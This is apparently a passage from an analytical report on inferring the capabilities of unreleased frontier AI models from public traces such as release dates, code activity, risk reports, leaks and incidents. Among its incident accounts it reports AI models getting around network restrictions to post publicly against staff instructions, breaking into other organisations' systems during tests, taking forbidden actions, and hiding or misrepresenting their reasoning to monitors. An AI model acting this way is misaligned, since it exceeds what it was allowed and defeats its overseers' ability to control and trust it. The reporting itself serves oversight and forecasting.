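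Leading AI companies now disclose little about the methods behind their best models, which is the work that would matter most. OpenAI disclosed neither the size nor the training compute of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's table of models gives training compute estimates for three open-weight models from the last three months of 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. It gives none for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 from the same period, or for the main models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between January and April 2026. A missing estimate means only that Epoch AI had none it was willing to record, but the pattern is what one would expect if the leading companies had stopped publishing the details that make an estimate possible.

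A company can also become more secretive without being ahead of its competitors. Meta published the parameters of its Llama 3 models in 2024, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's API. Muse Spark's ECI score of 155.1 was below those of OpenAI's and Google's best models at the time.

Companies still publish research, sometimes on systems that nobody outside can use. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "unreleased", with a publication date of 8 May 2026. It dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024, almost four months before the model's release. Companies have commercial reasons to publish such results, much as Joliot did, since a striking paper attracts recruits and investors and establishes who was first.

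Silence is therefore most useful as evidence in subjects where a company still publishes steadily, and at companies that normally describe their models in detail. It also helps to follow individual authors. If a group of researchers stops publishing and its members appear at another company, the move explains the silence. If they stay and publish nothing for a year on a subject where they used to produce a paper a month, the case is closer to Flyorov's. People with other sources checked his suspicion, and prompting such a check is probably the best use for this kind of silence.

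### Release dates and changes of leader

Release dates are easier to count than papers, and each release comes with a public model that outsiders can test. Epoch AI's table gives the dates and ECI scores for the main models in two series:

| Model | Release date | Days since previous model | ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.7 | −0.3 |
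| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.7 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 155.9 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.2 | +2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | | 143.4 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 144.7 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 | 149.9 | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.3 | +5.4 |
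| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 156.2 | +0.9 |

The time between releases did not predict the size of the next improvement. OpenAI's longest interval, 98 days, ended with a model that scored no higher than the one before. Its two 28-day intervals ended with gains of 4.0 and 0.2 points. The scores are uncertain by several points, so some of the small changes may not be real.

Frequent releases are also compatible with ordinary progress. OpenAI released five models in the 259 days after GPT-5 and gained 8.2 points, or about 12 a year. Anthropic released four in 329 days and gained 12.8 points, or about 14 a year, which matches the trend for the frontier as a whole. OpenAI released models more often but improved no faster, so a company that releases more often may be dividing the same progress into smaller steps. Points gained per year are a better guide than the number of releases.

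A long gap between model releases is ambiguous, because the company may be struggling, testing for longer, or reserving computing power for a larger model. Regular releases also don't rule out a more capable internal model. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 after 70 days, almost the same interval as before, although its staff had been using the more capable Mythos Preview since February.

OpenAI's median interval in the table is seven weeks, the same as the median stay at the top of the ECI. That is roughly what would happen if several companies had equally capable models in-house and the lead went to whichever had released last. The margins are often tiny. For example, GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, when the interval around each score was about ten points wide.

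How quickly a company responds to a rival's release can be more informative than which company takes the lead. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Neither could have trained and tested its model that day in response to the other's, so both already had finished models. A company that regularly responds to rivals within days probably keeps a model in reserve, but the model it releases is often only slightly better than the rival's, as the 0.6-point difference between these two suggests.

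Companies also ship features between model releases, and analysts can count them in public release notes. The count depends on how many product engineers a company employs, what it calls a feature and how good its coding tools are. A feature that needs a more capable model might reveal something new, but anyone can test it once it is on sale, so by then it is part of the public frontier.

### Code in public view

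Much of the software around AI is open source, so anyone can see who changed it and when. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured activity in AI repositories on GitHub that belonged to 224 organizations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents, with the three quarters to June 2026. The amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183%. This excludes 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests in a quarter. Regular contributors had to be active in all four quarters, so the figure describes people who kept working on these projects.

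Code output at AI developers nearly tripled, but Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period, a figure they treat as a minimum. Contributors with such traces increased their code by 202%, not much more than the 183% for the whole group. The traces are therefore weak evidence of who relied on AI, and they don't show whether the AI was a public model or a more powerful internal one. Human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line as in 2024 on changes with detected AI use, and 46% as many on the rest. Some of the extra code may have had less scrutiny, or needed less.

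Counts of AI-labeled code are rising even faster. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87% of them. Developers can choose whether to credit a tool, and their habits change, so the count mostly measures how widely customers use and acknowledge a public product.

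AI's share of the code is also a poor guide to how much more code people produce. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) uses a classifier to identify AI-written functions in more than 30 million GitHub commits. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that average commits per repository fell from 19.2 to 7.7 a month after AI adoption, but its main models showed no reliable immediate jump at adoption, and the later decline was not statistically significant. The fall could also have other causes, since projects often become less active with age and developers who use agents may save their work in fewer, larger commits.

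*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) assesses public traces as a way to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. It rates activity in public repositories as easy to collect but of only medium value. It rates work that continues without human pauses, such as bursts of commits over several days, as low in value because it is easy to imitate. That low rating seems to apply to capability too, since a company can run a weak agent all night as easily as a strong one.

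### A company that doubled its output

Public repositories are a poor substitute for a company's private ones, where most of its work happens. The study by He and colleagues is valuable because it used a company's private records. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double engineering productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of who used the AI tools, when and how heavily.

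Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company approached its target only in the tenth month. The increase in pull requests combines the effect of AI with everything else that changed, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. Developers started at different times, and 113 in the sample never started, so the researchers could use a staggered difference-in-differences design to subtract changes that affected everyone.

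The main estimate from He and colleagues is a gain of 1.46x at the level of use in April 2026. About 12% came when a developer began to use AI, and the rest built up with continued use. A less strict version of the model gives 1.72x. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, give average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time, because they attribute the company-wide surge of early 2026 to the date rather than to AI use. Their preference for the main estimate is debatable, since developers decided for themselves when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

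The records mostly count against the possibility that staff, knowing their target, met it by dividing the same work into more pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, new features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But automated review largely replaced human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. None of these checks measures how much the additional code accomplished.

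An AI company doesn't need an unreleased model to double its output per engineer. One company reached 2.09x using commercial tools, mainly Claude Code. It was reportedly an unusually favorable site, so 2.09x is closer to the most that companies could get from public tools by April 2026 than to the average. Output per engineer well above that would be harder to explain without better internal tools, though public tools have improved since.

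Output is also a poor guide to when a better model arrived. Anthropic released three stronger models between September 2025 and February 2026, and He and colleagues tried to measure a separate jump in output for each. As a check, they tested August 2025, which they believed had no launch, and found an effect as large as those for the three models. That check was flawed, because Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both came out that month. But the three release dates also coincided with a steep rise in AI use across the company, so the researchers could not separate the models' effects from that rise. They had complete internal logs, so an outsider counting releases and public commits has little chance of dating a better model's arrival.

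Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856, about 20x, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7x. The computing that a company devotes to internal use may therefore rise sharply while its staff's output rises modestly.

### From more code to more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains from AI coding tools beyond lines of code to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers across three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete tasks on their own. They identified adopters from Microsoft's usage records and from public traces, such as instruction files for Claude Code.

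Many developers who seem not to use AI may use it privately, which would make them a poor comparison group. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They found no difference in trends between the two groups before adoption, and they ran the same test on coding tools without AI to check that the method did not produce gains by itself. The estimates for all three generations together are:

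| What the researchers counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Code commits rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also found that the number of new applications rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores.

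Their explanation is that people still have to do part of the work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship, and more code can't easily replace that effort. In their model, if the output of one stage rises by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output rises by

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how heavily the stage depends on the previous stage's output, and ρ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply that ρ is about −3, which means the output is a poor substitute for human effort.

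Suppose θ is 0.5. If the earlier stage produces 2.8 times as much, the next stage produces 1.24 times as much. If the earlier stage produces ten times as much, the next stage still produces only 1.26 times as much, and even an unlimited increase in code would raise that figure only slightly. Under these assumptions, a company with a secret model that wrote code far faster than any public one would release about 2% more software than a company with ordinary tools, so an observer could not distinguish the two companies by counting their releases.

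The study has limits that matter for AI companies. It covers public repositories, with only a partial check on private ones, and does not cover software that companies build for their own use. The developers in the sample adopted agents by the end of 2025, so the study does not test later models. AI company staff also spend much of their time on experiments and training runs, which may depend more on computing power than on code review.

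The small response of releases also depends on people still handling the later stages. If an internal model could review changes, test them and prepare releases as well as it wrote code, releases could rise nearly as fast as code. A sustained rise in releases, with no matching rise at companies that use the same public tools, would be stronger evidence of such a model than a surge in commits. A company that had lowered its standards for shipping could show the same pattern, so an analyst would also need to check the quality of the releases.

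## Leaks, published results, incidents and company reports

Some traces concern a particular unreleased model. The company may describe the model in a safety document, publish results the model produced, or briefly lose control of it, or an employee may talk about it to a journalist. These traces are the best evidence outsiders have that such a model exists, though most reveal much less about its capability. Job advertisements, release dates and public code, by contrast, reflect everything a company does, so an analyst has to guess how much of a change comes from an unreleased model.

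### Anthropic's Model 2

The most detailed public account of an unreleased model is Anthropic's description of Model 2 in its Risk Report of August 2026. Anthropic publishes these reports, with redactions, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The August report calls Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has stronger safeguards. Model 2 was therefore probably also somewhat more capable than Claude Fable 5, the best Claude on general sale.

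*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post about the report, quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable". Elsewhere Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. Axios reported that staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

The numbers are just as mixed. On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Zvi Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so either the test is noisy or progress on it isn't steady. Model 2 beat that best earlier score by only 8 points.

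Anthropic also wrote that Model 2 was a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz infers from this that Model 2 is probably several releases ahead for internal purposes, but the comparison only sets an upper limit on the lead. That limit is roughly 7 points on Epoch AI's index, where Opus 4.6 scores 155.3 and Fable 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, scores 162.5. The comparison is as consistent with a lead of 1.5 points as with a lead of 5.

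Mowshowitz has a better reason to think that 1.5 points is too low. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for its own research and didn't train it in the wide range of skills that the index rewards. Anthropic also admitted that its most concrete tests no longer detect increases in capability. Both points suggest that Model 2's lead was larger in research work than on the index, though nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much larger.

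The Risk Report was already out of date when Anthropic published it on 14 August, because it covered events only up to 15 July and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between those dates. The company plans a new Risk Report every three to six months, so a model that staff began using on 16 July would first appear in one between mid-November and mid-February. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February 2026 report applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It therefore did not cover Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic's staff first used on 24 February.

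### What METR saw from the inside

Outsiders learned about Anthropic's next models sooner than that, because METR had been working inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff had access to data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with employees. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

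METR described three recent unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that training ended in July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3 and September to October for Model 4. Model 2 was already in heavy use by 15 July, so staff must have started using it before training ended or within two weeks afterwards.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 around 10 November, a few days after METR's report. The report used codenames, so Fable 5.2 may be the model it calls Model 3 or Model 4. An analyst who had counted all three Anthropic models in the report as internal-only could have been wrong within a week.

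METR's figures also allow a rough estimate of the gap. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the growth of Anthropic's capability index at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR, which included newer, unreleased models, found 1.9 and attributes the difference to them. If those models account for the whole difference after a year of faster growth, they add 0.2 years of progress at the old rate, or five to six weeks at the new one. METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and a few new scores usually move a fitted trend by less than their own lead over it, so the true gap could easily be twice as large. Still, the estimate agrees with the 1.5 points for Model 2.

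The unreleased models also change the apparent trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single step up at Mythos. He thinks that interpretation fails when the internal models are included.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said the details could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see. METR could at least disclose how much its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which companies don't usually do in their own reports.

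METR's access also allowed a comparison between a public claim and the private version of the same document. In the public Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

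A factor of two is also the point at which Anthropic's policy calls for much stronger safety measures, if AI plausibly caused the doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought that the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the company was. A company at 1.2 would have had little reason to mention a factor of two and could have given a lower ceiling. When a company denies having passed a specific threshold, outsiders should usually assume that it is close to that threshold.

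### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI has disclosed much less about GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal story of 28 September that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but dropped the plan because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized.

The story puts a useful bound on timing but almost none on capability. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and 25 days later it already had a successor close enough to release that it had chosen a month. The version number, 6.1, suggests a modest improvement, but companies pick version numbers partly for marketing, and a model can fail a safety test because it is more persistent or less obedient without being much more capable.

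OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the story. If the new model is an improved GPT-6.1, its public scores are an approximate upper bound on the capability OpenAI had in September. The bound is only approximate because OpenAI may have sacrificed some capability to make GPT-6.2 cheaper and better behaved. OpenAI may also have kept using GPT-6.1 internally after shelving its release.

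The cancellation came during a wider pause. OpenAI disclosed in safety measures published on 18 November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past the restrictions on its network access, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Nothing in the account besides the dates suggests that this research model was GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI could have had two unreleased models with similar faults. At the recent pace, eleven days of progress is about 0.4 ECI points, so the pause barely changes an estimate of OpenAI's internal frontier.

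### What the law makes companies report

Anthropic chose to publish its information about Model 2. Its policy is voluntary, and the company handles legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents.

SB 53 applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. The 90-day example run in the discussion of training compute would use more than twice the FLOP threshold. Developers that meet both thresholds must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from their own internal use of models. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks, which makes fabricated claims in safety documents less likely.

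SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so a model that only employees use doesn't need one. For internal use, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office. The state's public-records law doesn't cover these summaries, so California officials may know about an unreleased model that nobody else outside the company has heard of.

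Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to evade oversight in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. From 2027 the office will publish anonymous, aggregated summaries each year, but these won't show which company had which model.

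The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. It is less clear how this applies to a model that a company never sells. The act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts some purely internal uses, but says that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the rules. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state.

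These laws mostly move information from companies to officials. Outside analysts benefit indirectly, if an official leaks the information or a legislator asks questions in public. Congressman Greg Casar asked such questions in a published letter after Anthropic's security incidents, and the dates in it help measure how late outsiders learn about such events.

### Mathematical results

Companies sometimes demonstrate an unreleased model by publishing its work. Mathematics suits this because others can check the results without access to the model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the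 paper.

The remaining manuscripts have no such check. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. So the number of established theorems is smaller than the number of papers (722) by an unknown amount. The count also doesn't measure how many results are important, since a model can produce many small results if given enough small problems.

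In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had built with an unreleased "research" version of Claude, according to an Axios report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). The hypothesis concerns where a particular function equals zero, which controls how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have tried to prove it since 1859. Many proposed proofs have failed, sometimes because of a gap that specialists took months to find.

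A presentation is an early stage of verification. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, requires publication in a recognized outlet, then a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so it couldn't recognize this proof before late 2028. Specialists may reach a settled opinion much sooner, especially if someone formalizes the argument. Until then, an analyst should give some weight to the possibility that the proof is wrong, in which case it would show only that the model can help write a long, plausible argument.

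If a result is correct and the model did the essential work, it puts a floor under the model's best performance in one field. It reveals little about typical performance, because the company chooses which successes to publish and seldom says how many attempts failed. Suppose that a model has a 0.3% chance of solving each of a thousand hard problems. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 95%

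A company whose model fails on 997 of every thousand problems would almost certainly still have a striking result to announce. The announcement would look the same if the model solved half of the problems and the company published only its solution to the most famous one.

The cost is also unknown. A thousand attempts at $1,000 each would cost $1 million, which is negligible for a company that spends billions on computing every six months. Few customers would pay that much for one answer, and the company's own staff couldn't work that way every day. Alpöge, a professional mathematician, may also have contributed more through his choice of approach and corrections than an outsider can tell from the finished proof.

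An earlier OpenAI model shows how poorly an impressive result predicts reliability. In May 2026 the company announced that an internal model, which it called general-purpose, had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. But when staff used the model for other work, it took actions that they had forbidden. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models also became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions.

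The announcement was more useful for dating the model. OpenAI had it by May and on 20 July still described access as limited and internal. The lag was therefore at least two months, or about 2.3 ECI points at the recent rate of progress.

Outsiders can also test whether a feat is evidence of a gap by giving the same problem to the best public models, with a similar amount of help and computing. If a public model also solves it, the likelihood ratio falls close to one. The test only works if the public model hasn't learned from the published solution, so it's best to run it soon after the announcement, with models whose training ended before it.

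### Incidents

Accidents avoid part of the selection problem because companies don't choose them as demonstrations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity test. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI admitted that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. This is good evidence that the unreleased model existed and that OpenAI was running it at scale.

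The internal model's capability is harder to infer because a public model took part in the same attack and there were many agents. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. A few agents using the public model might have done the same with more time, or might have had no chance. Without an experiment that separates the two models, the incident gives a lower bound only on the capability of the whole group.

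The internal model that disproved Erdős's conjecture also left a trace on GitHub. During an evaluation, staff gave it a public benchmark in which people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found an improvement to the training method. The staff had told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission to a public GitHub repository. The model got around restrictions on outside access and posted the submission. OpenAI noticed and closed the submission quickly, then paused internal use of the model until it had new safeguards.

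Other competitors had already seen the post and used the idea. Six later records, from 3,030 training steps down to 2,890, cite the submission. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made one of the submissions that built on it, during a test by the AI company Prime Intellect. So the original submission, an unreleased model's work, was visible to the people best able to judge it. The quality of the idea was still weak evidence of a stronger internal model, since a good researcher could have found it, or a public model could have found it by luck.

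OpenAI explained that earlier models had stopped trying to post when they met the same restrictions, while the new one kept trying for an hour. This shows greater persistence and some skill at finding weaknesses, both of which were hard to see in the submission itself.

Incidents are also rare, so outsiders can infer very little from a year with no reported incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models, one of them unreleased, had breached three real organizations during evaluations. Mowshowitz writes that the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs. That is about one breach per 47,000 runs. A company could use a strong internal model heavily and have no incident, or have one and fail to notice it.

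The letter from Rep. Casar's office criticizes Anthropic for exactly that failure. The earliest breach happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The Hugging Face attack came to light faster because it had a victim who noticed and said so. These delays, along with those for Anthropic's unreleased models, can be compared directly:

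| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part | 8 to 10 days |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic finishes training Model 2 | July | 14 August | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Anthropic finishes training Model 3 | August to September | 5 November | 5 to 14 weeks |
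| Anthropic finishes training Model 4 | September to October | 5 November | 1 to 9 weeks |

At 14 points a year, the internal frontier moves about 3.5 points in three months, so a trace that arrives three months late is out of date by more than Model 2's measured lead over Mythos 5. The table includes only events that somebody eventually disclosed, so typical delays are probably longer than those it shows.

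### What employees tell journalists

Leaks about upcoming products are the easiest to check, because outsiders can compare them with what the company releases. By 19 October 2026 Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*, had reported that Anthropic was about to release a model with better reasoning and intuition. This was probably Fable 5.2, which came out about three weeks later. The earlier leak about Claude Mythos also concerned an upcoming product. Reporters whose sources are often wrong about releases are soon found out, which gives outsiders a reason to trust those with a good record. Outsiders can't check claims this way when they concern a model that the company never releases.

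The most prominent claim about such models came from Axios on 24 November. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than any they have released, and staff have struggled to control them in tests. Some reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The sources also said people at both companies are discussing whether to keep future frontier models in-house and whether to train new ones at all. unwire.hk points out that neither company has made a formal decision on either question.

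In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that stronger models exist. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements might slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, which matches the delay disclosed in its prospectus. The lack of a denial is only weak evidence that stronger models exist, because denying it would signal that a company had nothing better coming.

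The 24 sources are weaker evidence than they seem, because colleagues read the same internal messages and see the same demonstrations, and some of them may only be repeating what others told them. If the sources were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would multiply the odds of the claim by about 17,000. With this overlap, they may provide little more evidence than two or three independent sources would. Their number does make it very unlikely that Mills relied on one person's invention or misunderstanding.

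"Far more powerful" doesn't give the size of the gap, either. Mills published two weeks after Fable 5.2 came out and a week after GPT-6.2 did. If her sources were comparing internal models with those releases, the gap was large. But interviewing two dozen people usually takes weeks, so some of them may have been comparing internal models with the previous public ones. Employees also often use models without the safeguards that customers get, so capability isn't the only difference they notice.

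Staff impressions have overstated the effect of internal models before. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort, and estimated that capabilities were progressing at about twice the earlier rate. The polls measured individual productivity rather than the company's overall pace, but staff interviewed anonymously will probably show similar enthusiasm.

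People who describe internal models have financial reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November, and a rumor that a company has a model too powerful to sell can raise the value of its employees' shares. Company leaders who want industry-wide limits also benefit if the public believes such models exist. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" two days before Mills's article, and Amodei had asked the industry to slow down in September. Some of Mills's sources want their companies to stop training new models, and may therefore notice alarming results more than dull ones.

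Employees and companies also have motives not to invent such stories. An employee who talks to a reporter risks being fired and losing shares, and few people would take that risk for a story they didn't believe. A company that admits it can't control its own models could lose customers and bring in regulators. Some of Mills's sources said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which a marketing campaign wouldn't include. These points are stronger evidence that the sources were sincere than that they were accurate.

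Anthropic's formal documents seem to err toward understatement. The company has legal reasons to avoid overstatement and policy reasons not to declare that it has crossed a threshold, and in August its public wording stayed just below one. The measured lead in July was 1.5 points, while testimony in November described a far larger one. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic finished two more models in the meantime. A reasonable estimate of Anthropic's lead over its own public models in late November is 2 to 5 ECI points. Defending a higher figure would require evidence from inside the company, of the kind METR had.

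## Combining the evidence, with Claude Mythos Preview as a test

An analyst who follows a company usually has several weak traces and no strong one. The analyst can use Bayes' rule to combine the traces by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the traces are independent. Two traces are independent if seeing one doesn't make the other more likely once the analyst knows whether the company has a stronger model.

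Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that a company is a generation ahead in-house, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then sees three traces with a likelihood ratio of 3 each. If the traces are independent, the odds become

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, or a probability of 87%

If all three have the same cause, the analyst has seen only one piece of evidence, and the odds become

1/4 × 3 = 0.75, or a probability of 43%

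Different traces often share a cause. A new round of investment can pay for chips, construction and recruitment in the same quarter, whether or not the company has a better model.

Analysts often don't know whether traces share a cause, and even a small chance that they do matters. Suppose there are three traces, each of which appears in 60% of cases with a stronger model and in 20% of cases without one. With some probability, a single event decides whether all three appear. Otherwise, they appear independently.

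| Chance of a shared cause | Combined likelihood ratio | A 20% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 87% |
| 10% | 9.4 | 70% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 50% |
| 100% | 3 | 43% |

A 10% chance of a shared cause cuts the combined ratio by about two-thirds. If the company has no stronger model, a shared cause produces all three traces in 2% of cases, while separate coincidences produce them in only about 0.7%.

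To allow for this, the analyst can take the traces one at a time and ask how surprising each one still is, given those already counted:

odds after = odds before × ratio of trace 1 × ratio of trace 2 given trace 1 × ...

A second newspaper story with the same source as the first gets a ratio of one. A story from a different source gets a higher ratio, but usually a lower one than it would have had alone.

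Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of these methods because outsiders eventually learned when Anthropic's staff first used it and how well it scored.

### 1 March 2026: nothing public

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review. Five days later, outsiders did not know about the internal release, the review or the reason for it. According to Anthropic, it had never held such a review before internal use, and held this one because results during training had suggested very strong abilities.

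They did know that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. They also had a few dated lags, including GPT-4's seven months and lower bounds of one to four weeks for the models of late 2025. A lag of one to four months would have been a reasonable guess. At 14 ECI points a year, that lag would put the best internal model 1.2 to 4.7 points above Opus 4.6, which scores 155.3.

Because capability rises in steps, the analyst also had to ask whether staff already had the next model. The median interval before Anthropic's last three main releases was 75 days, which suggested the next release would come around 21 April, 51 days away. If the lag between staff getting a model and its release was equally likely to be anything from one to four months, there was about a three in four chance that staff already had it.

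The lack of any leak was no evidence against a stronger model, since leaks rarely come within five days. Anthropic had also published a new version of its safety policy in February. This was only slight evidence that it was preparing for a stronger model, with a likelihood ratio barely above one, because companies revise such policies for many reasons.

### 27 March 2026: a leak and a confirmation

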